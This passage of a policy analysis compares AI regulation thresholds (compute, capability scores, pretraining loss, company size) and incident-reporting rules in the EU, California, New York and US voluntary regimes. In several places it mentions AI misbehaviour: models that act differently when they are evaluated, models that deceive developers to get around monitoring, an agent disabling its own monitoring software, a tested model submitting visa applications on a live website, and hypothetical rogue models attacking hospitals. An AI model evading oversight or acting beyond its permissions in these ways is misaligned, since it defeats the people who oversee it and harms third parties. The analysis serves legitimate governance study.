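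Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, because their abilities are the least understood, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. If it is meant to prevent a particular harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less training compute to gain that ability. The EU's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, which suggests the first aim. California's definition of catastrophic risk describes a fixed amount of harm, so its threshold should be falling.

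A compute threshold would have to fall a long way to keep covering the same abilities. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, an ability that required 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the US executive order introduced that figure, would have required about 5 × 10^23 three years later. That is only five times the EU's threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A law that used the lower figure would cover many ordinary models, and most of their developers would have little to report.

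### What could replace compute, or supplement it

#### Capability tests

A law could apply to any model that scores above a set level on capability tests. This would capture gains from better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which training compute measures badly or not at all. Lawmakers could use tests of specific dangers, such as finding software flaws, or a general scale like the one Ho and colleagues built. Epoch AI already publishes an index based on their method, and Anthropic has an internal version, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 and Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scored 179.4.

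Kaplan argues that capability scores are also hard to manipulate. To get a low score, a developer would have to make its product worse and lose customers, or lie about the result, which an auditor might discover. This argument is weaker if the model behaves differently during tests. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being evaluated among the four Claude models Kaplan compared.

The main objection to capability tests is still that their results come late. A developer could test unfinished versions during training, but reinforcement learning near the end can change the results considerably.

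A general score can also miss a specialised danger, because a model with a mediocre average might still be excellent at breaking into computers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involved images. Scores also depend on the instructions, tools and inference compute a tester allows. When Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's, it tested Claude in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI models in their public ones, so the comparison was not quite like for like. A statute that used scores would have to specify the test conditions and update them as the tests became too easy.

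#### Pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it stays informative after models reach full marks on other tests. Unlike a count of operations, it also reflects improvements in algorithms.

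Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A rule covering models with a loss below 0.89 would have included GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable o3.

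Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar observation about a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.2 is 0.237 and OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.761, but these come from different tests, so their ratio does not measure how much better one model is. A law that used loss would have to require every developer to use the same test text, and somebody would have to keep that text secret so that developers could not train on it.

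Developers could also make their pretraining loss look worse without much harm to the finished product, for example by changing the last part of the pretraining schedule. Customers do not buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a company would lose little by doing this.

#### The size or spending of the developer

Rules can also apply to a company as a whole, regardless of how much compute its individual models took to train. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, the text of a proposed ballot measure, lists several possible tests, including a market valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, annual spending of more than $500 million on AI research, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also lists a compute threshold of 10^26, which a commission could adjust. A separate requirement is based on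 the capabilities of the company's systems.

A rule of this kind would have solved the problem with the Claude models, because it would cover Anthropic however efficiently the company trained them. Research spending fits particularly well with Kaplan's description of AI development, in which experiments use much of the compute. The main objection is that a rule based on size would miss small companies, which can also build dangerous models, especially as the cost of a given capability falls. A high valuation may also reflect investors' enthusiasm more than anything the company has built.

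California's vetoed SB 1047 was instead based on spending on each model. Its $100 million threshold would not have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost a few tens of millions. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the bill also had a $10 million threshold for fine-tuned models and would have raised its dollar figures each year with inflation. Those increases would have moved the threshold in the wrong direction, since developers can build a model of a given capability for less money each year.

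*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes measuring all the compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities. Westover and Sheffield want to use this measure to slow development, but lawmakers could also use it to decide which companies to regulate. The total would include the experiments behind an efficient model as well as the final training run.

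Deciding which work improves capabilities is difficult. A company could describe an experiment as safety research even if it also makes the model more useful. Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much than too little, but would ignore work that uses very little compute. They concede that the simplest reliable definition would count everything an AI company does, but they want to leave companies some compute for safety work and for serving the public. A regulator would need access to detailed internal records to apply their narrower definition.

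#### A threshold that changes

The simplest reform would keep compute as the measure and update the threshold regularly. The European Commission can already do this without a new law. In California, an early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power in response to opposition, according to the California State Assembly. Officials there can now only recommend changes.

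Automatic reductions would avoid the delay, but the law would need to specify a rate. If a legislature reduced 10^26 by a factor of six each year, the threshold would be 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The evidence for that rate is consistent with a threshold anywhere from 10^26 (no reduction) down to 4 × 10^22, so the formula would look much more precise than it was. Leaving the decision to a regulator allows for judgement but makes it harder for companies to plan, because a developer preparing a six-month training run needs to know whether the law will cover the resulting model.

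Lawmakers could reduce this problem by attaching only lighter duties to the compute threshold. A company that expected to exceed 10^25 operations, for example, might only have to notify the regulator, protect the weights and test the model for dangerous capabilities. Heavier duties would begin if the tests found such capabilities. Companies with harmless models would still pay for testing. Some capable models would eventually be trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so the regulator would also need a power like the European Commission's to designate models below the threshold.

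California is considering broader changes. A November 2026 state report recommended that the government set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement does not mention the 10^26 threshold. The Department of Technology's first recommendation on that definition is due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Anthropic's disclosure.

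## What must be reported, to whom and how fast?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a deadline in days. The provision, Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires providers to document these incidents and report possible corrective measures. A provider that investigated for three weeks before reporting could argue that it needed the time, and the AI Office would have to show that it didn't.

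The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for its signatories. California and New York set theirs by statute, but those statutes cover far fewer kinds of event.

### The Code's deadlines

In Measure 9.3 of the Code's safety chapter, Samwald and colleagues set four limits for a signatory's first report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
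| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are presumably calendar days, because the chapter specifies "business days" for some other deadlines.

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, so more serious harms do not always have shorter deadlines. The Code does not explain why, but one plausible reason is that an attack may still be spreading, and an early warning could protect other targets. If an event falls into several categories, the company has to meet the shortest deadline. For example, if a model carries out a cyberattack on a hospital and a patient dies, the company has five days to report it, or two if the attack also causes serious and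 irreversible disruption to the hospital.

Signatories must report without waiting for proof if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm. The only exception to the time limits is for "exceptional circumstances", which the measure does not define.

The first report must cover seven points, to the best of the company's knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
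2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material is available about the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report. It can add two harder items later. One is a root-cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The other is any pattern in the company's monitoring data that may be connected to the incident, such as a series of near misses. A near miss does not require a report of its own.

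Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Resolving an incident means taking steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company decides when it has done enough, so it has some control over when the final report is due. If it takes three months to resolve an incident, the AI Office could wait about five months for the complete analysis, although the updates must include new information as it becomes available.

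Companies also have to prepare for incidents before they happen. Samwald and colleagues point out that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and systems may have overwritten it by the time the company discovers the incident. For example, if a company deletes its records of an AI agent's actions after 30 days, it may be unable to explain an attack it discovers after 40 days. Signatories therefore commit to tracking relevant information before an incident and keeping their incident documentation for at least five years.

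The European Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form's fields follow the Code's list. act legal noticed that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, even though the process includes all three.

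Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm act legal compares this to the EU's data-protection rules, under which reporting a data breach to the authorities does not automatically lead to a penalty, but is unsure whether the principle will hold in practice. The Code does not grant immunity, so a company's lawyers may still worry that a frank root-cause analysis will be used as evidence against the company.

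### Does the theft of a model count if it hurts nobody?

The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
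- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If a thief copies a model's weights and does nothing with them, harm to property is the only one of these that might apply. The Commission's draft treats property damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and a developer can still use a model after someone has copied it. But the draft also lists other factors, including the wider effects of the damage, and it was written for a different part of the Act, so it does not settle whether the theft counts.

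The gap could matter even for signatories, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A signatory could argue that a theft with no further harm is not a "serious incident" and needs no report. This seems the weaker reading, because Measure 9.3 lists the "exfiltration" of model weights, which the glossary defines to include access or transfer by any unauthorised person. There would have been little reason to list it separately if a breach counted only after causing one of the four harms.

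A provider that has not signed the Code has a better argument for not reporting. It has to comply only with the Act, which does not list cybersecurity breaches or set a reporting deadline in days. The AI Office could still use the Code as a benchmark for what a responsible provider does.

### The separate rule for high-risk AI systems

Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting rule for "high-risk AI systems". These are products rather than models, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls part of a power grid. They may contain a general-purpose model, but many do not, and the rule applies regardless of training compute.

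This rule has no practical effect yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since delayed the rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives the current start dates for incident reporting:

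- **2 December 2027** for systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and law enforcement;
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are products, or safety components of products, under EU product-safety laws.

The regulation postponed the parts of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. It did not formally postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter, but the effect is the same because a company can't report an incident involving a high-risk system until the law classifies some systems as high-risk. The delay does not affect Article 55.

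Once Article 73 takes effect, a provider will normally report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. There is no separate limit for cybersecurity breaches.

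Under the 2026 regulation, providers of many high-risk systems will report to the AI Office instead if they also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, if a company builds a recruitment tool on its own model and the tool rejects women on a large scale, the company will report to the AI Office under Article 73. It may also have to report under Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk. Providers of some systems, including tools for managing critical infrastructure, will still report to national authorities.

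The Commission's draft guidance covers only Article 73, but it gives some idea of how the Commission understands "serious incident", a term Article 55 also uses. Under the draft, an AI system causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the incident. The link can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result to choose the wrong treatment.

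The guidance is much stricter about what makes a disruption "irreversible". Examples include the permanent loss of patient records and damage to a power substation that would take years to replace. An attack that blacked out a city for three days would probably not qualify if the grid was undamaged and engineers could restart it. The Code's two-day limit uses the same words, so a model provider could argue that it doesn't cover such a blackout either, although the provider would still have to report a cyberattack within five days. If a provider under Article 73 cannot tell within two days whether the damage is irreversible, the Commission wants it to send an initial report anyway.

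Under Article 73, a provider must also contact the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates and changes to log files. A provider that wants to fix a dangerous fault quickly therefore has another reason to report it promptly.

### What counts in California and New York

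The state laws require reports of "critical safety incidents". The amended RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, lists four kinds, and California's law lists the same four.

| Kind of incident | Does it require death or injury? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Not always, because more than $1 billion in property damage can be enough |
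| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No, but it must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour |

For weight theft and loss of control, the injury does not have to be serious. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if the model causes an accident that breaks someone's wrist. If the model instead does $900 million of property damage and injures nobody, the developer does not have to report it unless the incident also involved the kind of deception in the last row.

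Frontier developers have 15 days to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. They will have 72 hours to report incidents to New York's DIGIT. Smaller frontier developers have the same deadlines as large ones.

New York and California both give developers 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither statute clearly states that this alert replaces the ordinary report, so a careful developer would send both.

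The 24-hour rule mainly covers incidents that have already hurt someone and may soon hurt others. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, which enters a water company's computers and is about to contaminate the supply. This clearly endangers lives, but it is not yet a critical safety incident under the definition because nobody has died or been injured. The 24-hour duty therefore does not apply unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

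The states also require much less information than the EU's Code. Their reporting forms must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Neither statute requires a root-cause analysis, regular updates or a final report, though a developer that learns more "may file an amended report".

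Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for developers and the public. A hospital that suspects an AI model of attacking its network could use the portal even if the developer has said nothing. California must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. New York's law makes the same distinction.

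### Who can read the reports

Incident reports are mostly confidential. California and New York exempt them from their public-records laws. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover information that the Code's signatories send to the AI Office. In some cases, the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but its publication measure does not mention incident reports.

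California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. New York's office may send them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. The National Law Review reports that New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

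The public will get an annual summary at most. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports start a year later and must also include any recommended changes to the law. Neither state may publish information that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

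Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank, and publishing the details of an attack too early could help someone repeat it. But so few companies train frontier models that it will be hard to hide which one reported an incident without leaving out most of what happened. If there is only one incident in a year, an aggregated report may contain little beyond that fact. Other developers could then fail to learn of a weakness in their own models, unless officials or the company alerted them separately.

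### When the clock starts

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline looks much stricter than California's 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the shorter deadline as an improvement on California's law. It also says that New York requires developers to report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which may be a more important difference.

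California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" the incident, but the reporting section does not define "discovers". Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, so a company could argue that it had not discovered the incident until it had confirmed both the loss of control and the resulting harm. The Attorney General could reply that the company discovered the incident when its staff first saw strong evidence.

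New York gives developers less room for this argument. The 72 hours run from the time a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. The statute does not specify that the earlier of these applies, but letting a company rely on the later one would make the reasonable-belief test almost useless. The National Law Review warns companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation.

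Under the EU's Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. If a company reads about a cyberattack in the news and learns weeks later that the attackers used its model, the five days it has to report start on the later date.

Suppose a developer loses control of a frontier model, which attacks a hospital on 1 June 2027, and a patient dies. On 3 June an engineer finds records of the model inside the hospital's network and connects them to news reports of the death. On 1 July the company's investigators confirm that the attack caused it. Assuming there is no imminent risk to anyone else, these are the deadlines:

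| Rule | If the clock starts on 3 June | If the clock starts on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 6 June | 4 July |
| EU Code, 5 days for a cyberattack | 8 June | 6 July |
| California, 15 days | 18 June | 16 July |

The wording of New York's law and the Code suggests the earlier start, because the engineer's evidence would support a reasonable belief and shows the model's involvement. California's deadline could be either 18 June or 16 July, depending on which start applies. That 28-day difference is more than twice the 12-day difference between the two states' limits. A 72-hour limit that started only after confirmation would expire 16 days later than a 15-day limit that started with the engineer's evidence.

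All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company that monitors its models badly can get more time to report. To prevent this, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, social media posts and research papers. They must also tell users and companies that build on their models how to report problems. In California and New York, only large frontier developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents.

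A regulator investigating a late report will need to establish who knew what, and when. The National Law Review advises companies to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they decided whether to report it. These records could protect a company that acted promptly, but they could also show that an engineer had warned the company a month before it told anyone.

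| | EU: Code of Practice | EU: Article 73 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Clock starts | Awareness of the model's involvement | Awareness of the serious incident | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief that it occurred |
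| First report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate limit | No separate limit | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Later reports | Every four weeks, then within 60 days of resolution | An incomplete first report is allowed | Amendments are optional | Amendments are optional |
| In force | Since August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying duties since August 2026 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |

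### A theft discovered on 1 March 2027

Suppose a company has signed the Code and sells access to a model in the EU, California and New York. Training the model took 3 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds every threshold. On Monday 1 March 2027, the company's security team finds that an outsider has copied the model's weights. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

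| Where | What is due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | First report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Saturday 6 March |
| EU, under the Code | First update, if the incident is unresolved and the company sent its first report on 6 March | Saturday 3 April |
| EU, under the Code | Final report | 60 days after resolution |
| California | No incident report | None |
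| New York | No incident report | None |

The first EU report can be short. The company has to identify the model, say when the theft happened as far as it knows, and describe the evidence and how it has responded. If it doesn't know how the thief got in, it can say so and explain later. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June.

If the company had not signed the Code, it could argue that the theft was not a serious incident under the Act. Even if the AI Office disagreed, the only deadline would be "without undue delay".

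The California and New York laws do not require the company to report the theft, because it has not led to death or injury. If the company neglected the security measures in its published safety framework, it may have broken those laws, but that would not make the theft a critical safety incident. The company could tell the states voluntarily, and separate laws on data breaches or other crimes might require it to notify someone.

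Now suppose a criminal group uses the stolen model to attack a hospital and a patient dies. The company learns of the death and its model's role on Monday 22 March. Because the theft has now resulted in a death, it has become a critical safety incident in both states. The company must report it to New York by Thursday 25 March, to the AI Office by Saturday 27 March and to California by Tuesday 6 April. If the group is still attacking hospitals and more patients could die, the company must also alert the police or another appropriate authority by Tuesday 23 March. The company could have known about the theft for the three weeks before 22 March without having to report it under either state's AI law.

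## Why do voluntary regimes often leave out thresholds and deadlines?

AI companies were making voluntary commitments to governments and to each other before any of these laws took effect. Most of these commitments name the dangers a company should look for, but none of the main ones except the EU's Code of Practice has a compute threshold or a known deadline for reporting an incident.

### What the companies promised

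In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves, and would share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other developers. The commitments covered generative models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, but included no method for comparing models. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that the Biden administration was also developing an executive order and intended to pursue legislation, so it evidently did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

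That October the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima process. Its list of risks is longer and includes nuclear risks and threats to democratic values. Under the code, developers should work towards reporting incidents to governments, researchers and others, but it names no office to receive the reports. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. The framework is a questionnaire about how a company manages risks and incidents, and a company can complete it without disclosing any incidents.

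The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, contain thresholds for risk rather than compute. Each company promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Each company chooses which risks to consider and where to set the thresholds. The companies also had to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, but this deadline did not apply to incidents.

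Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, six companies have tried it out so far: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities. Companies that receive this information may use it only for safety and security. The information goes to competitors, and the Forum is still exploring how to share it with governments.

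The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the one-page text in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*. Each company commits to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the whole system. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

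The Accord calls for companies to identify and resolve problems "promptly", but it does not require them to tell anyone outside the company except, in effect, the auditor. If a company discovered that its model had broken into a bank, it could keep every promise in the text by fixing the fault and informing its board and auditor, without telling the bank or the government.

| | Compute threshold | Named risks | Deadline for incidents | Who receives the information | Sanction |
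|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Weapons, cyber, self-replication, bias and others | None | Governments and other companies, unspecified | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023, and reporting framework, 2025 | None | Weapons, cyber, self-replication, threats to democratic values and others | None | Governments, researchers and others; the OECD publishes questionnaires | None |
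| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None, but companies set their own risk thresholds | "Severe risks", which each company defines | None | The public, with more detail for home governments | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | None described | Model flaws, outside threats, dangerous capabilities | None described | Other member companies | None described |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended access to systems | None | The company's own board | None |
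| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Takes the AI Act's 10^25 | Four compulsory risks and a broader search | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |

Companies also write their own policies. OpenAI, for example, published a reporting framework in September 2026. A company acting alone can set precise thresholds and deadlines because it does not need its competitors to agree. But it also decides whether an event qualifies, and it can rewrite the policy later. Putting such a policy into a safety framework under California's law would make it harder to ignore, because the law requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

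### What "must" means without a statute

The US government's language became much firmer in October 2026. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications on a live government website. The Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

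The Force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to the Axios report summarised in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The Force named no penalty or means of enforcement, although *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

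*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The Force is not a regulator. Developers also had no process to follow, and the Force did not assign Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to develop one until its first meeting, on 15 October. "Immediately" is also hard to apply because nobody has said when the reporting period starts.

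Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. But those agencies can act only if a company has broken a law. Prosecutors might bring charges over a break-in, but that is different from punishing a company for reporting it late. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promises to report every incident and then hides one may face more legal risk than one that promised nothing. This gives lawyers a reason to keep voluntary promises vague.

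The Force's members have not consistently treated reporting as mandatory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that on 17 October Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which implies that reporting was not already required. The Force's recommendations to the president are due in February 2027.

A government can still get companies to do what it wants without a statute. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that officials had no specific authority to block the expansion, and that Anthropic could in theory have refused but would have risked worsening its relationship with the administration. The same pressure could persuade a company to report an incident, but it works best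 when officials already know that something has happened. The main purpose of a reporting rule is to alert them to events they don't know about.

### The October practices

On 16 October, a week after the Force's statement, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA).

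The document is much more precise than the Accord about what to report. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator has imposed. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An event can qualify as either even if nobody is hurt and no outside system is involved. For example, an agent disabling the software that monitors it during a test could be a control incident even if an engineer stopped it within seconds.

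One large exclusion covers agents that misbehave because an attacker planted hidden instructions. The agencies treat these actions as "instructed", so they don't count as control incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company executive objects that this leaves potential victims with a blind spot. The distinction is reasonable for studying what agents do on their own, but less useful to a company responding to an agent that has entered its database.

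National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the order of reporting. A developer should first notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised and meet any legal reporting duties. It should then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with the NSA's security centre for AI and NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Finally, it should inform the public where appropriate and, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, do so "as early as feasible".

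The practices include a definition and named recipients, which the other American commitments lack, but they still don't set a reporting deadline in days. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If they do, a court could eventually give the phrase "as early as feasible" some legal force, but only after an incident and a lawsuit.

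### The reasons companies and officials give

The companies' clearest stated concern is that what they disclose will be used against them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing information depends on trust and quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary scheme can trigger a legal duty to report.

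Companies have good reason to fear candid reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Competition law is another worry, because rivals who meet to agree on safety standards could be accused of collusion. The Accord commits its signatories to regular meetings to agree on such standards, and Mowshowitz considers that close to an antitrust waiver in practice, though not a formal one.

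Officials seem to share the concern about liability. In November, members of the Force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report more, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News. But CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, describes protection for providers of critical infrastructure, so it is unclear who would benefit. Either way, in about a month the Force had moved from threatening unspecified consequences to offering incentives.

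Fear of liability explains why a company would want to control what it discloses, but it explains the lack of a deadline less well. A company could send a confidential notice within three days, reporting only that a model had entered an outside system and that it was investigating. This would reveal little about what the engineers had done wrong. The notice would establish a date by which the company knew of the incident, which might help a plaintiff, but the company's internal records would probably show that too.

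The Forum's paper describes incident reporting as happening within a "defined window" and recommends that the window allow for thorough analysis. The Forum objects to deadlines set on the assumption that the company has already found the root cause, not to all deadlines. The EU's Code addresses this by having companies report basic facts first and the causes later.

A second stated reason is that the technology is changing and experts have not agreed on the right categories. The Forum describes the field as "nascent" and wants precise definitions before governments impose reporting duties. NIST is still examining what information organisations need to share about AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

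A compute threshold can go out of date as algorithms improve, which is a good reason not to write one into an agreement that may last for years. The White House commitments of 2023 instead referred to the best models of the time, and the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds. Reporting deadlines don't have this problem. Uncertainty about definitions could still justify waiting to set one, since a company cannot meet a 72-hour deadline if it does not know which events count. But the October practices largely removed that difficulty by defining the events, and the agencies still didn't set a deadline.

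The current US administration has also said it prefers light rules. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that in September Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad conduct. He called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Michael worried that without a framework the public trusted, "535 legislators" might write a law that killed the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. On this view, a voluntary regime is partly a way to prevent binding legislation.

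This explanation fits the Accord well but the 2023 commitments poorly. In July, the Biden administration accepted promises without a compute threshold. In October, it issued an executive order that included one, relying on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require information from companies. The administration had no obvious objection to thresholds, since it used one when it imposed a legal duty.

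### The reasons that have to be inferred

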